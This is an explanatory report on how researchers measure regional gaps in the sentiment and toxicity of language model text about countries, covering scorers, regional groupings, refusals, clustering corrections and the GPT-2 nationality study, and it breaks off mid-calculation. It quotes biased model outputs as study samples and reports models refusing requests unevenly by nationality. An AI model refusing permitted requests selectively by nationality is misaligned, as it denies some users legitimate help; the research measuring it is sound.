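# Regional disparities in the sentiment and toxicity of language model outputs: how they are measured and what they show

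## What does a regional sentiment or toxicity gap measure?

A regional sentiment or toxicity gap is the difference in average score between texts that language models write about one part of the world and texts they write about another. Researchers ask the models to write about the people, cities and customs of many countries, then use software to score how positive (sentiment) or offensive (toxicity) each text is.

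*Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, by giving it sentence openings that differed only in the nationality named. One continuation described French people as "so proud of their tradition and culture". Another said Afghan people were "as good as you think", then called them "very poor at most things". The researchers generated a hundred stories for each of 193 nationalities and scored them from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Stories about the French averaged 0.375, and stories about the South Sudanese averaged −0.728. Frequent adjectives included "good", "best" and "strong" in the French stories and "dead", "desperate" and "illegal" in the South Sudanese ones.

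People ask chatbots for travel advice, stories, help with schoolwork and background on places they have never seen. Travel and stories alone made up about 3% of the ChatGPT queries analysed in *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2024). A reader with no other source may know a country only through the model's description. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories for 236 countries from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They found much the same plot nearly everywhere, in which a small community is revived by its traditions, with local details such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine. They worry that local ways of telling stories could fade if people rely on such models for their own speeches and reports. Both studies examined only texts and did not measure effects on readers.

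### From prompt to gap

*Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure for comparing social groups, and the work on countries follows it closely. A researcher writes a prompt with a slot, such as "The ___ people are", and fills the slot with each nationality in turn. The model produces several texts per prompt, because it picks words partly at random and one text is weak evidence. A word list, a classifier or another language model then scores each text for sentiment or toxicity.

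A country's average is the mean score of its texts. A region's average is commonly the mean of its countries' averages, and the regional gap is one region's average minus another's. Some researchers, such as Akyürek and colleagues, divide instead of subtracting, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Venkit and colleagues also ran a control prompt with no nationality in it, "The people are", to get the model's ordinary tone as a reference point.

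The slot can also hold an image. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash described images of street scenes, which the study groups into five large world regions or twenty smaller ones. Descriptions of scenes in Australia and New Zealand had a mean sentiment of 0.968, and the individual models' means ranged from 0.951 to 0.997. The study also reports results for a "Global South" that includes everywhere outside Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand. This definition includes Japan, so readers who take the term to mean poor countries will misread the comparison.

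### Sentiment, toxicity and regard

A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text's wording is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, used one simple scorer that counts the positive opinion words, p, and the negative ones, n, and returns p/(p + n), or 0.5 if the text has neither. Three positive words and one negative word give 0.75. Most scorers are more elaborate, and their scales differ. A score of 0.375 is mildly positive on the scale from −1 to 1 that Venkit and colleagues used, but mildly negative on a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. Many studies report a positive-sentiment rate instead of an average score, which is the share of texts about a place that the tool labels positive.

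A toxicity score is a tool's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. For most of the past decade, the standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition comes from comment moderation and fits awkwardly with a travel guide or a short story, because neither is part of a discussion.

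According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective's toxicity scores measure neither how severe a remark is nor how much the people who labelled it agreed, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight readers in ten would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real body of text. The paper also separates toxicity from hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as ethnicity or religion and can be polite. "Toxicity proxy" is a safer name for all such automatic measures, including hate and offensiveness classifiers.

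Regard is a label for how a text makes a group look. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because sentiment covers the whole sentence, regardless of whom the positive or negative words describe. For example, a sentence about a person "known for his kindness" who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard. Another, in which someone "was a pimp and her friend was happy", has positive sentiment but negative regard.

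The three measures can easily give different results for the same sentence. The examples below are invented sentences about an invented country, Tavoria. The sentiment and toxicity columns give the results expected from a typical tool, and the regard column gives a careful reader's judgement.

| Invented text | Sentiment | Toxicity | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The flood killed hundreds and ruined the harvest, and still Tavorian families took in strangers who had lost their homes." | Negative | Low | Positive |
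| "Tavorians are lovely, simple people, always smiling and so thankful when visitors show them how things work." | Positive | Low | Negative |
| "When a Tavorian family moves in next door, it is wise to change the locks." | Near neutral | Low | Negative |

The flood sentence would lower Tavoria's average sentiment, although nobody in Tavoria would have reason to object to it. The sentence about simple, smiling people would raise the average. The slur in the sentence about locks is only implied, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses this sort of implicit hate speech. Toxicity classifiers also make the opposite error. Akyürek and colleagues show a GPT-2 sentence in which a bride is raped; a classifier gave it a toxicity score of 0.98, although it does not insult brides or women.

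Sheng and colleagues had people label about 300 generated sentences for both sentiment and regard, then computed rank correlations, where 1 means that the two labels put the sentences in the same order. The correlation was 0.95 for prompts about respect ("was known for") but 0.70 for prompts about jobs, since the wording of a job is usually neutral even where the job carries a stigma. Scores from an automatic sentiment tool correlated less with the human regard labels, at 0.69 for respect prompts and 0.54 for job prompts. The study's groups were defined by gender, race and sexual orientation, but if the pattern carries over to nationality, sentiment should be a fair proxy for regard with prompts that elicit adjectives and a poorer one with prompts that elicit a life story.

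Sentiment and regard scores can disagree much more on text from chat models. In *Quite Good, but Not Enough*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2024) asked GPT-3.5 in English what stereotypes people have about the people of each of 195 countries. The answers' average sentiment was between 0.82 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed, yet a regard classifier labelled 76 to 78% of the same answers negative. At the least random setting the average sentiment was 0.819, which means that no more than 36% of the answers can have scored 0.5 or below. At least two in five answers were therefore both positive in sentiment and negative in regard. The prompt did ask for stereotypes, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their tools work at the sentence level and may not suit longer passages. Even so, researchers using only the sentiment scorer would have concluded that these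 answers were mostly positive.

Regard classifiers do not solve this problem either. Zhu and colleagues say that their metrics, including regard, fall short on benevolent bias, which is expressed as praise. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of older characters in generated stories, makes the same point about harm that lies in a text's assumptions when its language is neutral or kind. A worldwide average would also largely hide offensive material if it were concentrated in particular regions. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) found this pattern, with offensive stereotypes for particular regions and mostly neutral or inoffensive cultural details for most countries.

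Some researchers therefore report several measures together. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes BOLD, a benchmark of sentence openings from Wikipedia that comes with scorers for toxicity, sentiment and regard. BOLD covers profession, gender, race, religion and politics, but not nationality. Akyürek and colleagues ran its gender prompts through GPT-2 and found that the measures disagreed. When the model generated fifty tokens (words or parts of words), the outputs for female prompts were 1.4 times as toxic as those for male prompts, but sentiment was almost the same. Two sentiment tools also disagreed on the direction of the difference, with one slightly in favour of women and the other slightly against. Scorers may also favour some countries over others, which is a separate problem.

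*REGARD* (2026) studied 19 models on 500 post-Soviet topics and, despite its name, is unrelated to the regard label. It argues that a single axis from negative to positive leaves out emotional intensity. Models that often gave generic answers also wrote with much less intensity (a correlation of −0.81), a difference that an ordinary sentiment score would miss.

### What an average hides, and what a rate hides

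Even with one scorer and one set of texts, the choice of summary statistic can create or remove a gap. Suppose the scorer rates four texts about each of three regions from 0 to 1 and labels any text above 0.5 positive.

| Region | Scores | Positive-sentiment rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | 75% | 0.75 |
| B | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.20 | 75% | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |

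A and B have the same rate, but A's mean is 0.25 higher. The rate ignores how far above the cut-off a text scores, and it depends on where the cut-off is set. With a cut-off of 0.7, region A would keep its 75% and region B would drop to zero. The mean can hide negative texts. A and C have the same mean, although one in four texts about A is plainly negative and none about C is.

Huang and colleagues avoid the choice of cut-off by using all of them. They take the difference between two positive-sentiment rates at every cut-off from 0 to 1, ignore its sign, and average:

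W(A, B) = average over all cut-offs t of | share of A above t − share of B above t |

Statisticians call this the Wasserstein-1 distance. It is zero only when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. For A and B it is 0.25, the same as the difference in means, because A's scores are higher at every rank. For A and C it is 0.225, although their means are identical. In one test with real text, people rated the sentiment of 50 sentences that began "Libya is" and 50 that began "Iceland is", all from a model that Huang and colleagues had trained themselves, and the distance was 0.291. The distance measures how much two countries' texts differ but doesn't show which country fared worse, so one still needs the means as well.

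### Four different questions about models and places

Everything so far concerns what a model writes about a place. People who say that a model "is biased against" a country sometimes mean another kind of unequal treatment, which requires separate evidence.

A regional gap may refer to differences in how a model ranks places. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports how Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fifteen countries against each other on traits that include "vibes" and "beauty". For many pairs, the effect size was 1.00, the largest possible. A chatbot rarely writes unprompted that one country has better vibes than another, so asking it to compare countries can reveal a ranking that its ordinary prose does not.

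A regional sentiment or toxicity gap may also refer to differences in how a model classifies human-written text that mentions a place or a name typical of it. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) replaced the personal names in real texts with common names from a chosen country and counted how often a classifier's label changed.

Studies can also measure how a model treats users from a particular place. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether a user's stated nationality changes a model's answers about international conflicts. The answers did change, but seldom in a consistent direction. The net shift toward the user's own country was small in all seven models and statistically significant in only one, Qwen3.5-397B.

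A model could write warmly about Chad, rank it last for beauty, and give a Chadian user the same answers as anyone else, so the term "regional gap" needs a definition. From here on, it means a difference in the sentiment or toxicity of free text about places, with rankings and forced choices used as a check.

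## How is a comparison between regions built, and when is a gap large enough to count?

To compare regions, researchers choose a list of places, a way to group them, the wording of the prompts, the number of texts, a control prompt, a scorer and a method of averaging. Each choice can change the size of the regional gap, and some can change which region ranks last. Whether a gap is large enough to count depends heavily on how many countries it is based on, and often much less on how many texts the model wrote.

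### Choosing the places

Most studies start from a list of countries. Zhu and colleagues used the 193 member states of the United Nations plus the Vatican and Palestine. The UN Statistics Division's longer list, *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use* (often called M49), adds places where millions of people live, such as Puerto Rico and Hong Kong, as well as Greenland, Guam and uninhabited Bouvet Island. It has one entry each for Pitcairn and India, despite their very different populations. Neither list has a separate entry for Taiwan.

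A model given only a country's name may write about its capital or its wars, so some researchers use towns instead. Bhagat and colleagues drew up to 25 places per country from GeoNames, a public database that then held about 150,000 places with more than 1,000 inhabitants. They repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. In *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025) tested models' geographical knowledge. Some tests used all 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people, and another used the three largest cities in each country. A population cut-off gives populous countries many entries and some small countries none. Using three cities per country avoids this but leaves out rural life. Random towns cover more of a country, but they require many more texts, and a model with no information about a small town may describe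 the country instead.

### Choosing the regions

The UN Statistics Division's M49 standard groups countries by geography "for statistical convenience". Its regions are stable and familiar, but they put Japan and Afghanistan together in Asia. Researchers interested in wealth often prefer the World Bank's four income groups, which are based on national income per person and change every July. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), six countries moved up a group that year. Togo did so mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its income per person. A study that compares two years of model outputs by income group should therefore use the same year's groups for both.

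No official line divides North from South, though the split is easy to explain. The United Nations' *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* found no agreed method for separating developed from developing countries. The UN Statistics Division's *Regional groupings* explains that the UN's reports on its development goals used to make that division but then switched to geographic regions. Two studies of the "Global South" may therefore cover different countries.

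Even an established region's membership can change. The World Bank recently moved Afghanistan and Pakistan from South Asia to its Middle East and North Africa group. The Bank's *What happens when regional boundaries change* reports that income per person is more than 30% lower in the enlarged group than in the old one, although no country became poorer. It advises analysts to calculate results under both groupings.

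The same check can be done on model outputs. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, the study of street scenes, gives the mean sentiment and number of images for each of its twenty sub-regions. Averaging these figures into larger regions produces four different answers about where the models' descriptions are least positive.

| Grouping of the same 3,000 scenes | Lowest mean sentiment | Second lowest |
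|---|---|---|
| Five regions, each image counting equally | Africa (0.857) | Latin America and the Caribbean (0.859) |
| Five regions, each sub-region counting equally | Latin America and the Caribbean (0.845) | Africa (0.859) |
| Seven regions, each image counting equally | Central and Southern Asia (0.839) | Northern Africa and Western Asia (0.844) |
| Twenty sub-regions | Caribbean (0.772) | Western Africa (0.798) |

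All four rows are correct. Africa comes last in the first row by only 0.003, which is too small a gap to report as a main finding. The Caribbean comes last by a wider margin, but it has only 76 images, and the three models' means for it range from 0.508 to 0.970. The top of the ranking is steadier, with Oceania first and Europe and Northern America second in each of the first three rows. A result that holds across several reasonable groupings is more trustworthy than one that appears in only one, particularly if the researchers chose that grouping after seeing the scores.

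### Wording the prompt

A prompt can name a country ("people from Niger") or use a demonym, the word for its people ("Nigerien people"). Demonyms sound natural and direct the model towards people, whereas a country name can also bring up landscape and government. But demonyms are easier to confuse. "Nigerien" is one letter away from "Nigerian", and "Congolese" covers two countries. "Dominican" can refer to the Dominican Republic or to Dominica, so Zhu and colleagues wrote "Dominican - Republic" and "Dominican - Commonwealth", which are clear but unnatural. For countries with more than one demonym, such as "Afghan" and "Afghanistani", they used both and merged the answers.

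Some country names are ambiguous. Georgia is also an American state, Chad and Jordan are also first names, and "Guinea" also appears in the names of Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea. Researchers can reduce these errors by adding a capital city or continent to the prompt, but the added words can also affect the output. Reading a few texts per country takes little time and helps identify errors such as a story about the American state of Georgia instead of the country.

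The rest of a prompt's wording can matter more than the place it names. The regard classifier labelled as negative more than three quarters of the answers to Zhu and colleagues' question about stereotypes, but no more than 5% of the answers to "What do we know about X people?" The neutral question is closer to what users ask, but nearly every answer is positive, so differences between countries are hard to see. The question about stereotypes leaves more room for differences, but it prompts the model to produce the negative material being measured.

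Using many prompts makes a study's results less dependent on the wording of any one prompt. Bhagat and colleagues wrote twenty story prompts in four categories, such as childhood and a typical day, and gave each place one random prompt from each category. This covers more kinds of story without adding texts, but two towns may differ partly because they received different prompts. Giving every place all the prompts removes that problem but multiplies the number of texts.

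### Adding a control

A control prompt that names no place shows whether one region scores unusually low or the other unusually high. If texts about "the people" are 90% positive, a region at 92% is above the model's usual level and a region at 87% is below it. But the control may not be neutral, because a model given no place may write as if it had been given a particular one.

The street-scene study tested a related control by having models describe each image once without a cultural perspective and seven times from the perspective of someone from a named region. It then measured how much each regional description differed in meaning from the neutral one, with 0 for no difference. The average distance was 0.134 for Europe and Northern America and 0.174 for the other regions. The models' default point of view was therefore closer to a European or North American one, at least as the models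 portray it. Using a reference country such as the United States instead of a control prompt makes the comparison explicit, but every gap then depends on how the model writes about that country.

### How many texts, and how random?

Generating more texts per prompt reduces random noise, but the gain shrinks quickly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a test whose questions range evenly from very hard to very easy. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In a regional comparison, countries and prompts take the place of questions.

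The temperature setting controls how random the model's choices are. Setting it to 0 makes outputs easier to reproduce and removes most of the noise, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. Suppose 95% of a model's texts about one country and 60% of its texts about another are positive at an ordinary temperature. At temperature 0, the model writes roughly the same text about a given country each time. If the texts for both countries happen to be positive, both score 100% and the 35-point gap disappears.

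Temperature can also change the average. When Zhu and colleagues asked about the strengths and weaknesses of each nationality, 13% of answers showed negative regard at temperature 0 and 38% at 0.9. A study should use the temperature at which people use the model, or report results at several. The street-scene study used temperature 0, so its intervals reflect variation between images but not between repeated descriptions of the same image.

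### Refusals are missing data

Chat models sometimes decline to answer, and researchers commonly remove these refusals before scoring. This distorts the comparison if the model refuses more often for some regions than for others. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests in the North Korean condition and 20 of 60 in the American one, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. If all of Llama's remaining texts were positive, both nationalities would have a positive-sentiment rate of 100%, although the model would have produced a positive text for 28% of the North Korean requests and 67% of the American ones.

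This imbalance extends beyond North Korea. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested harmful prompts about many groups and found that those about American, Canadian and French groups were consistently among the least refused. Refusals can also depend on the order in which options appear. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which of two researchers to help, and Claude declined 5.7% of the time when the researcher from the Global North came first and 1.0% when that researcher came second. Leaving out these refusals may slightly inflate Claude's rate of choosing the Global South, according to the study.

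It is better to report each region's refusal rate beside its sentiment score, and then to check whether the gap between regions remains if all refusals count as positive or all as negative. Only counting refusals as negative would mix the tone of what a model writes with how often it refuses. Bhagat and colleagues did something similar with travel requests, where they counted replies stating that the model had no knowledge of the place and reported them separately.

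### Scoring and averaging

Word lists are a cheap way to score text and are easy to inspect, but they miss context. Classifiers handle context better but may fail on texts unlike those in their training data. LLM judges, which are language models used as scorers, can follow detailed instructions. *REGARD*, for example, used them to rate how pleasant, intense and dominant a text's tone was. LLM judges cost more, and their scores can change with the judge model or its instructions.

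A country's name may itself affect the score that any scorer gives a text. Swapping the place name and scoring the text again can show whether it does. Zhu and colleagues hid the nationality before scoring to reduce this risk, although words such as "sushi" can still reveal it.

Even scores from the same classifier may not be directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues and the street-scene study both scored English text with SiEBERT. Zhu and colleagues reported a score from 0 to 1, while the street-scene study subtracted the probability that a text is negative from the probability that it is positive, which gives a score from −1 to 1. A gap of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale is a gap of 0.10 on the −1 to 1 scale.

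The last step is to average the countries' results, weighting them either equally or by population. Equal weights make the Maldives count as much as India, while population weights give India 86% of the total in the World Bank's current South Asia, which has six countries. Suppose that 95% of texts about India are positive and 80% of texts about each of the other five are. The regional rate is then 82.5% with equal weights and about 93% with population weights. Equal weights are better for studying how a model treats countries, and population weights for studying how it portrays the country of a typical inhabitant. However, a population-weighted rate for South Asia mostly measures India, so it is a poor guide to the region as a whole.

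### Why a thousand texts may be worth ninety

Suppose two regions have ten countries each, and a model writes 100 texts about each country. If 92% of the texts about region A and 87% of those about region B are positive, the gap is 5 percentage points. The usual test divides this gap by its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance would produce, to get a number called z. By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because if there were no real difference, chance would produce a z that far from zero, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

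If all 1,000 texts per region were independent, the calculation would be:

- Variance of region A's rate: 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 = 0.0000736
- Variance of region B's rate: 0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000 = 0.0001131
- Standard error of the gap: √(0.0000736 + 0.0001131) = 0.01366
- z = 0.05 / 0.01366 = 3.66

If the texts were independent, chance would produce a z as large as 3.7 about once in 4,000 tries. Texts about the same country are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. If a model associates a country with drought, drought will turn up in many of the hundred texts about that country, and the hundredth will add little information to the first twenty.

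The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between countries in the same region. At 0, texts about one country are no more alike than texts about different countries. At 1, every text about a country gets the same score, so one text is as informative as a hundred. *GYROval* (2026), a study of the values that models express, gives the standard correction, known as the design effect:

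design effect = 1 + ρ × (texts per country − 1)

With ρ = 0.1, the rest of the calculation is:

- Design effect: 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9
- Corrected standard error: 0.01366 × √10.9 = 0.0451
- z = 0.05 / 0.0451 = 1.11

The gap is still 5 points, but a gap at least this large would now arise by chance about 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, which ran from 2.3 to 7.7 points, now runs from about −4 to 14, because each region's 1,000 texts carry only as much information about its average as 92 independent texts would (1,000 / 10.9).

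The result is sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.59 |
| 0.025 | 3.5 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.25 | 25.8 | 0.72 |

A ρ of 0.1 means that countries' underlying rates typically lie about 10 percentage points from their region's average, which seems plausible for regions as mixed as Asia or Africa. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also suggests that such values are realistic. It examined human and AI reviewers' comments on scientific papers and found correlations of 0.25 to 0.29 between comments on the same paper. Those correlations are on the log-odds scale and correspond to roughly 0.1 here when positive rates are near 90%. Researchers with several texts per country can estimate ρ from their own data.

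Adding countries would raise z much more than adding texts. With 1,000 texts per country instead of 100, z would rise only from 1.11 to 1.15. With 32 countries per region and the same rates, it would reach 1.98. A study would need about 64 countries per region to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, but Africa has only 54 UN member states.

Miller found that correcting for shared passages tripled the standard error for one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to a user's politics and background. Its large effects survived a similar correction, but several small effects of race and age did not.

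### Are the countries a sample?

If region A has exactly ten countries and the study includes them all, one can object that they are not a sample, because there are no other countries to which the result should generalise. This objection is right only if the question is whether this model, with these prompts, writes more positively about these ten countries than about those ten. Only the random variation between texts then matters, and the answer is a clear yes, with a z of about 3.9. This is slightly higher than 3.66 because differences between countries no longer count as noise.

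But a claim about regions usually also suggests that the region, or something its countries share, has to do with the difference. Countries vary anyway, so any two groups of ten will have somewhat different averages. If someone divided twenty such countries into two groups at random, a gap of 5 points or more would appear about a quarter of the time. The sample size for the broader claim is twenty countries, however many texts the model wrote.

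The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction for tests of AI systems in general. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A regional study should specify which of the two its results describe. Many headlines about regions rely on the broader meaning, so the corrected z is the right one for them.

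Twenty countries are also fewer than the correction usually needs. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for clustering, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time. A simple alternative is to average the scores of each country's texts, then use a t-test to compare the ten averages for region A with the ten for region B. With only 20 countries, the threshold for significance at the 5% level rises from 1.96 to 2.10.

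### Prompts are a second source of variation

Researchers also choose a study's prompts from many possible ones, and this choice can change the gap if some prompts affect one region more than another. Suppose that "Describe an ordinary day in X" produces no gap and "What challenges does X face?" produces a gap of 10 points. Using both equally gives a gap of 5 points, but a different mix could give anything from 0 to 10. A prompt that makes every country sound worse by the same amount does not change the gap, as long as both regions receive it.

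A few prompts give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this using simulated ratings from four prompts and three models. Repeated runs of each combination agreed closely, and most studies check only that. But the models ranked the responses differently, and the estimate of how much the prompts differed in severity was very uncertain, with the upper end of its interval about sixty times the lower end.

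Agreement between models is also limited as evidence of a regional gap. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) compared models' stereotype scores on Reddit posts linked to different countries. Every model scored higher on the Australian posts than on the Canadian ones, and by similar amounts. According to the study, this agreement does not show how precise the result is across posts, because every model was given the same ones. Likewise, if six models all favour the same ten countries, this shows that the models are alike but adds no countries to the comparison.

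Researchers can handle both sources of variation with a mixed model, a regression that estimates the regional gap and the variation around it together:

log-odds of a positive text = baseline + region + country + prompt + prompt × region

The "region" term is the gap. The "country" term allows each country to differ from its regional average, and the last term allows the gap to vary by prompt. NIST recommends models of this kind because they can give more precise estimates and show where the variation comes from, but they rely on more assumptions. With very few countries, a Bayesian version may be safer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating intervals on small sets of clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters worked well.

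A bootstrap needs fewer assumptions. The researcher draws ten countries at random from region A's ten, with repeats allowed, and does the same for region B. The researcher then draws a set of prompts in the same way, uses it for both regions, and calculates the gap from the texts for the drawn countries and prompts. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. The researcher must draw whole countries and whole prompts, because drawing single texts would wrongly treat them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups.

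Published intervals do not always include all the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of countries. *Refusal Is Not Scored* resamples whole prompts but compares only two nationalities, so it cannot show how much countries vary. The street-scene study resamples images. Its intervals show how much a region's score would change with other images, but they leave out part of the uncertainty from the limited number of countries. With ten countries per region, even the full bootstrap understates the variance between countries by about a tenth, so its intervals are slightly too narrow.

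### Many comparisons

A study can compare ten pairs among five regions, 21 among seven, and 190 among twenty. If no real differences existed, a 5% threshold would still produce nine or ten "significant" gaps among the 190, on average. Testing three models with two scorers would multiply that number by six. Trying several regional schemes adds more comparisons, which readers cannot see if the researchers report only one scheme.

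One remedy is to begin with a single test of whether the regions differ. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) did this for nine world regions when it compared how accurately models labelled descriptions of rituals. The study compared pairs of regions only after this test showed some regional difference for six of the seven models. It used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 36 pairs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0014.

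Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps a study reports. It finds more real gaps but lets more false ones through, so it suits a search for patterns better than a test of one claim. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the report. Naming one main comparison before collecting any texts avoids much of the problem.

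### Small gaps and high scores

A study should report the size of a gap with an uncertainty interval, because a statistically significant gap can be too small to matter and a large one can be uncertain. It should also report the rate for each region, because the same gap can look small or large depending on how it is expressed. In the example, 92% of region A's texts are positive, compared with 87% of region B's. Region A therefore has about 6% more positive texts in relative terms, while region B has over 60% more texts that are not positive.

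A ceiling effect can hide differences between regions when scores are near the top of the scale. When Zhu and colleagues asked "What do we know about X people?", the average sentiment over 195 countries was 0.996 out of 1. Even if the entire shortfall had come from one region of 50 countries, that region would have averaged about 0.984, less than 0.02 below the rest. A small gap on this measure is therefore not evidence that the model treats countries alike. Bhagat and colleagues also found some form of joy in about 99% of generated stories, so the presence of joy could hardly distinguish one region from another.

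When texts score near the maximum, researchers can measure something less common, such as sadness, or ask for comparisons. Zhu and colleagues showed annotators four texts at a time and asked which was the friendliest and which the most offensive. This method can distinguish two texts that would both score 0.99. But it produces a ranking, so some text will come last even if all of them are kind. Researchers can use it to detect a difference, but they need a separate measure to tell whether the difference is large.

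### What a study must report

To judge a regional gap, a reader needs:

- the full list of places, and the regional scheme with its source and year
- every prompt, including the control, and whether it used country names or demonyms
- the model version, the temperature, the dates and the number of texts per country and prompt
- the refusal rate for each region, and how the analysis treated refusals
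- the scorer, its scale and any cut-off, with evidence that it treats country names alike
- the weights used for averaging, and the score for each country
- the size of the gap, with an interval that allows for variation between countries and prompts
- the number of comparisons made, including those that showed nothing
- the result under at least one other reasonable regional scheme

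## Did the gap found in GPT-2 survive in chat models?

The gap partly survived. Chat models write far more positively than GPT-2 about almost every country, and they rarely write the kind of hostile stories GPT-2 wrote about some nationalities. Several chat models still write more positively about richer countries, but the size of that gap depends on the question, the scorer and the model. No published study appears to have measured both GPT-2 and chat models in a way that shows how much the regional gap shrank.

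Unlike a chatbot, GPT-2 never went through post-training. It continues a text with likely next words. OpenAI trained it on web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Given the words "The Libyan people are", it produces the sort of continuation found on such pages, which may resemble a war report or an angry comment.

### How the GPT-2 study worked

Venkit and colleagues used the prompt "The ___ people are" and limited each story to 500 words. They generated 100 stories for each of the 193 nationalities and 100 from the control prompt, for a total of 19,400. They read 15 stories per prompt to check that they differed from one another, and got nearly identical results when they repeated the whole process.

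They scored the stories with VADER, a list of words that people have rated from very negative to very positive. VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a text, adjusts for negation and emphasis, and converts the total, x, into a score between −1 and +1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.46, and a total of 10 gives 0.93. A story of several hundred words will therefore often score close to one end of the scale, so a country's average mostly reflects the share of its stories that were positive on balance. If every story scored −1 or +1, South Sudan's average of −0.728 would mean that about 86% of its stories were negative, and France's average of 0.375 would mean that about 31% were.

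To compare groups of countries with the control, the study used a measure called ScoreSense:

ScoreSense = average score of a group's stories − average score of the control stories

The researchers grouped countries by the World Bank's income categories and, separately, by their number of internet users.

| Group | Mean by income | ScoreSense | Mean by internet users | ScoreSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
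| High | 0.254 | −0.043 | 0.495 | +0.191 |
| Upper-middle | 0.178 | −0.124 | 0.256 | −0.047 |
| Lower-middle | 0.183 | −0.118 | 0.241 | −0.068 |
| Low | 0.089 | −0.213 | 0.176 | −0.124 |
| No data | – | – | 0.206 | −0.101 |

The control score, for GPT-2's stories about "the people" with no nationality named, was about 0.30 (the mean in any row minus ScoreSense). Only France, Finland, Ireland and San Marino scored higher. For the other 189 nationalities, including the fifth-placed United Kingdom at 0.287, naming the nationality made the stories more negative. Even the high-income group scored slightly below the control. Comparing rich and poor countries only with each other would not have shown this.

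Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia and South Sudan had the five lowest averages, from −0.701 to −0.728. "Terrorist" was among the five most frequent adjectives in the stories about Libya, Sudan and Tunisia. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) found similar associations in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model, with the prompt "The ___ person was known for". Arab nationalities often led to themes of extremism, such as "his extreme religious views" for a Yemeni person. Western nationalities led to themes of science, the arts and good character, such as a Belgian known for work on the first working quantum computer. These are selected examples of likely continuations and don't show how often each theme occurs.

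### Two correlations from nine averages

The study reports that average sentiment has a correlation of 0.935 with a country's economic status and 0.818 with its internet users. The published group averages give almost exactly the same figures, which suggests that the correlations were calculated across four income groups and five internet-use groups, not across the 193 individual countries. If the 0.935 had been calculated across countries, it would mean that economic status accounted for 87% of the variation in their sentiment.

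The calculation for income ranks the groups from 1 (low) to 4 (high) and correlates the ranks with the means in the table:

- The average of the four means is 0.176.
- From low to high, the means differ from it by −0.087, 0.007, 0.002 and 0.078.
- The ranks differ from their own average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.
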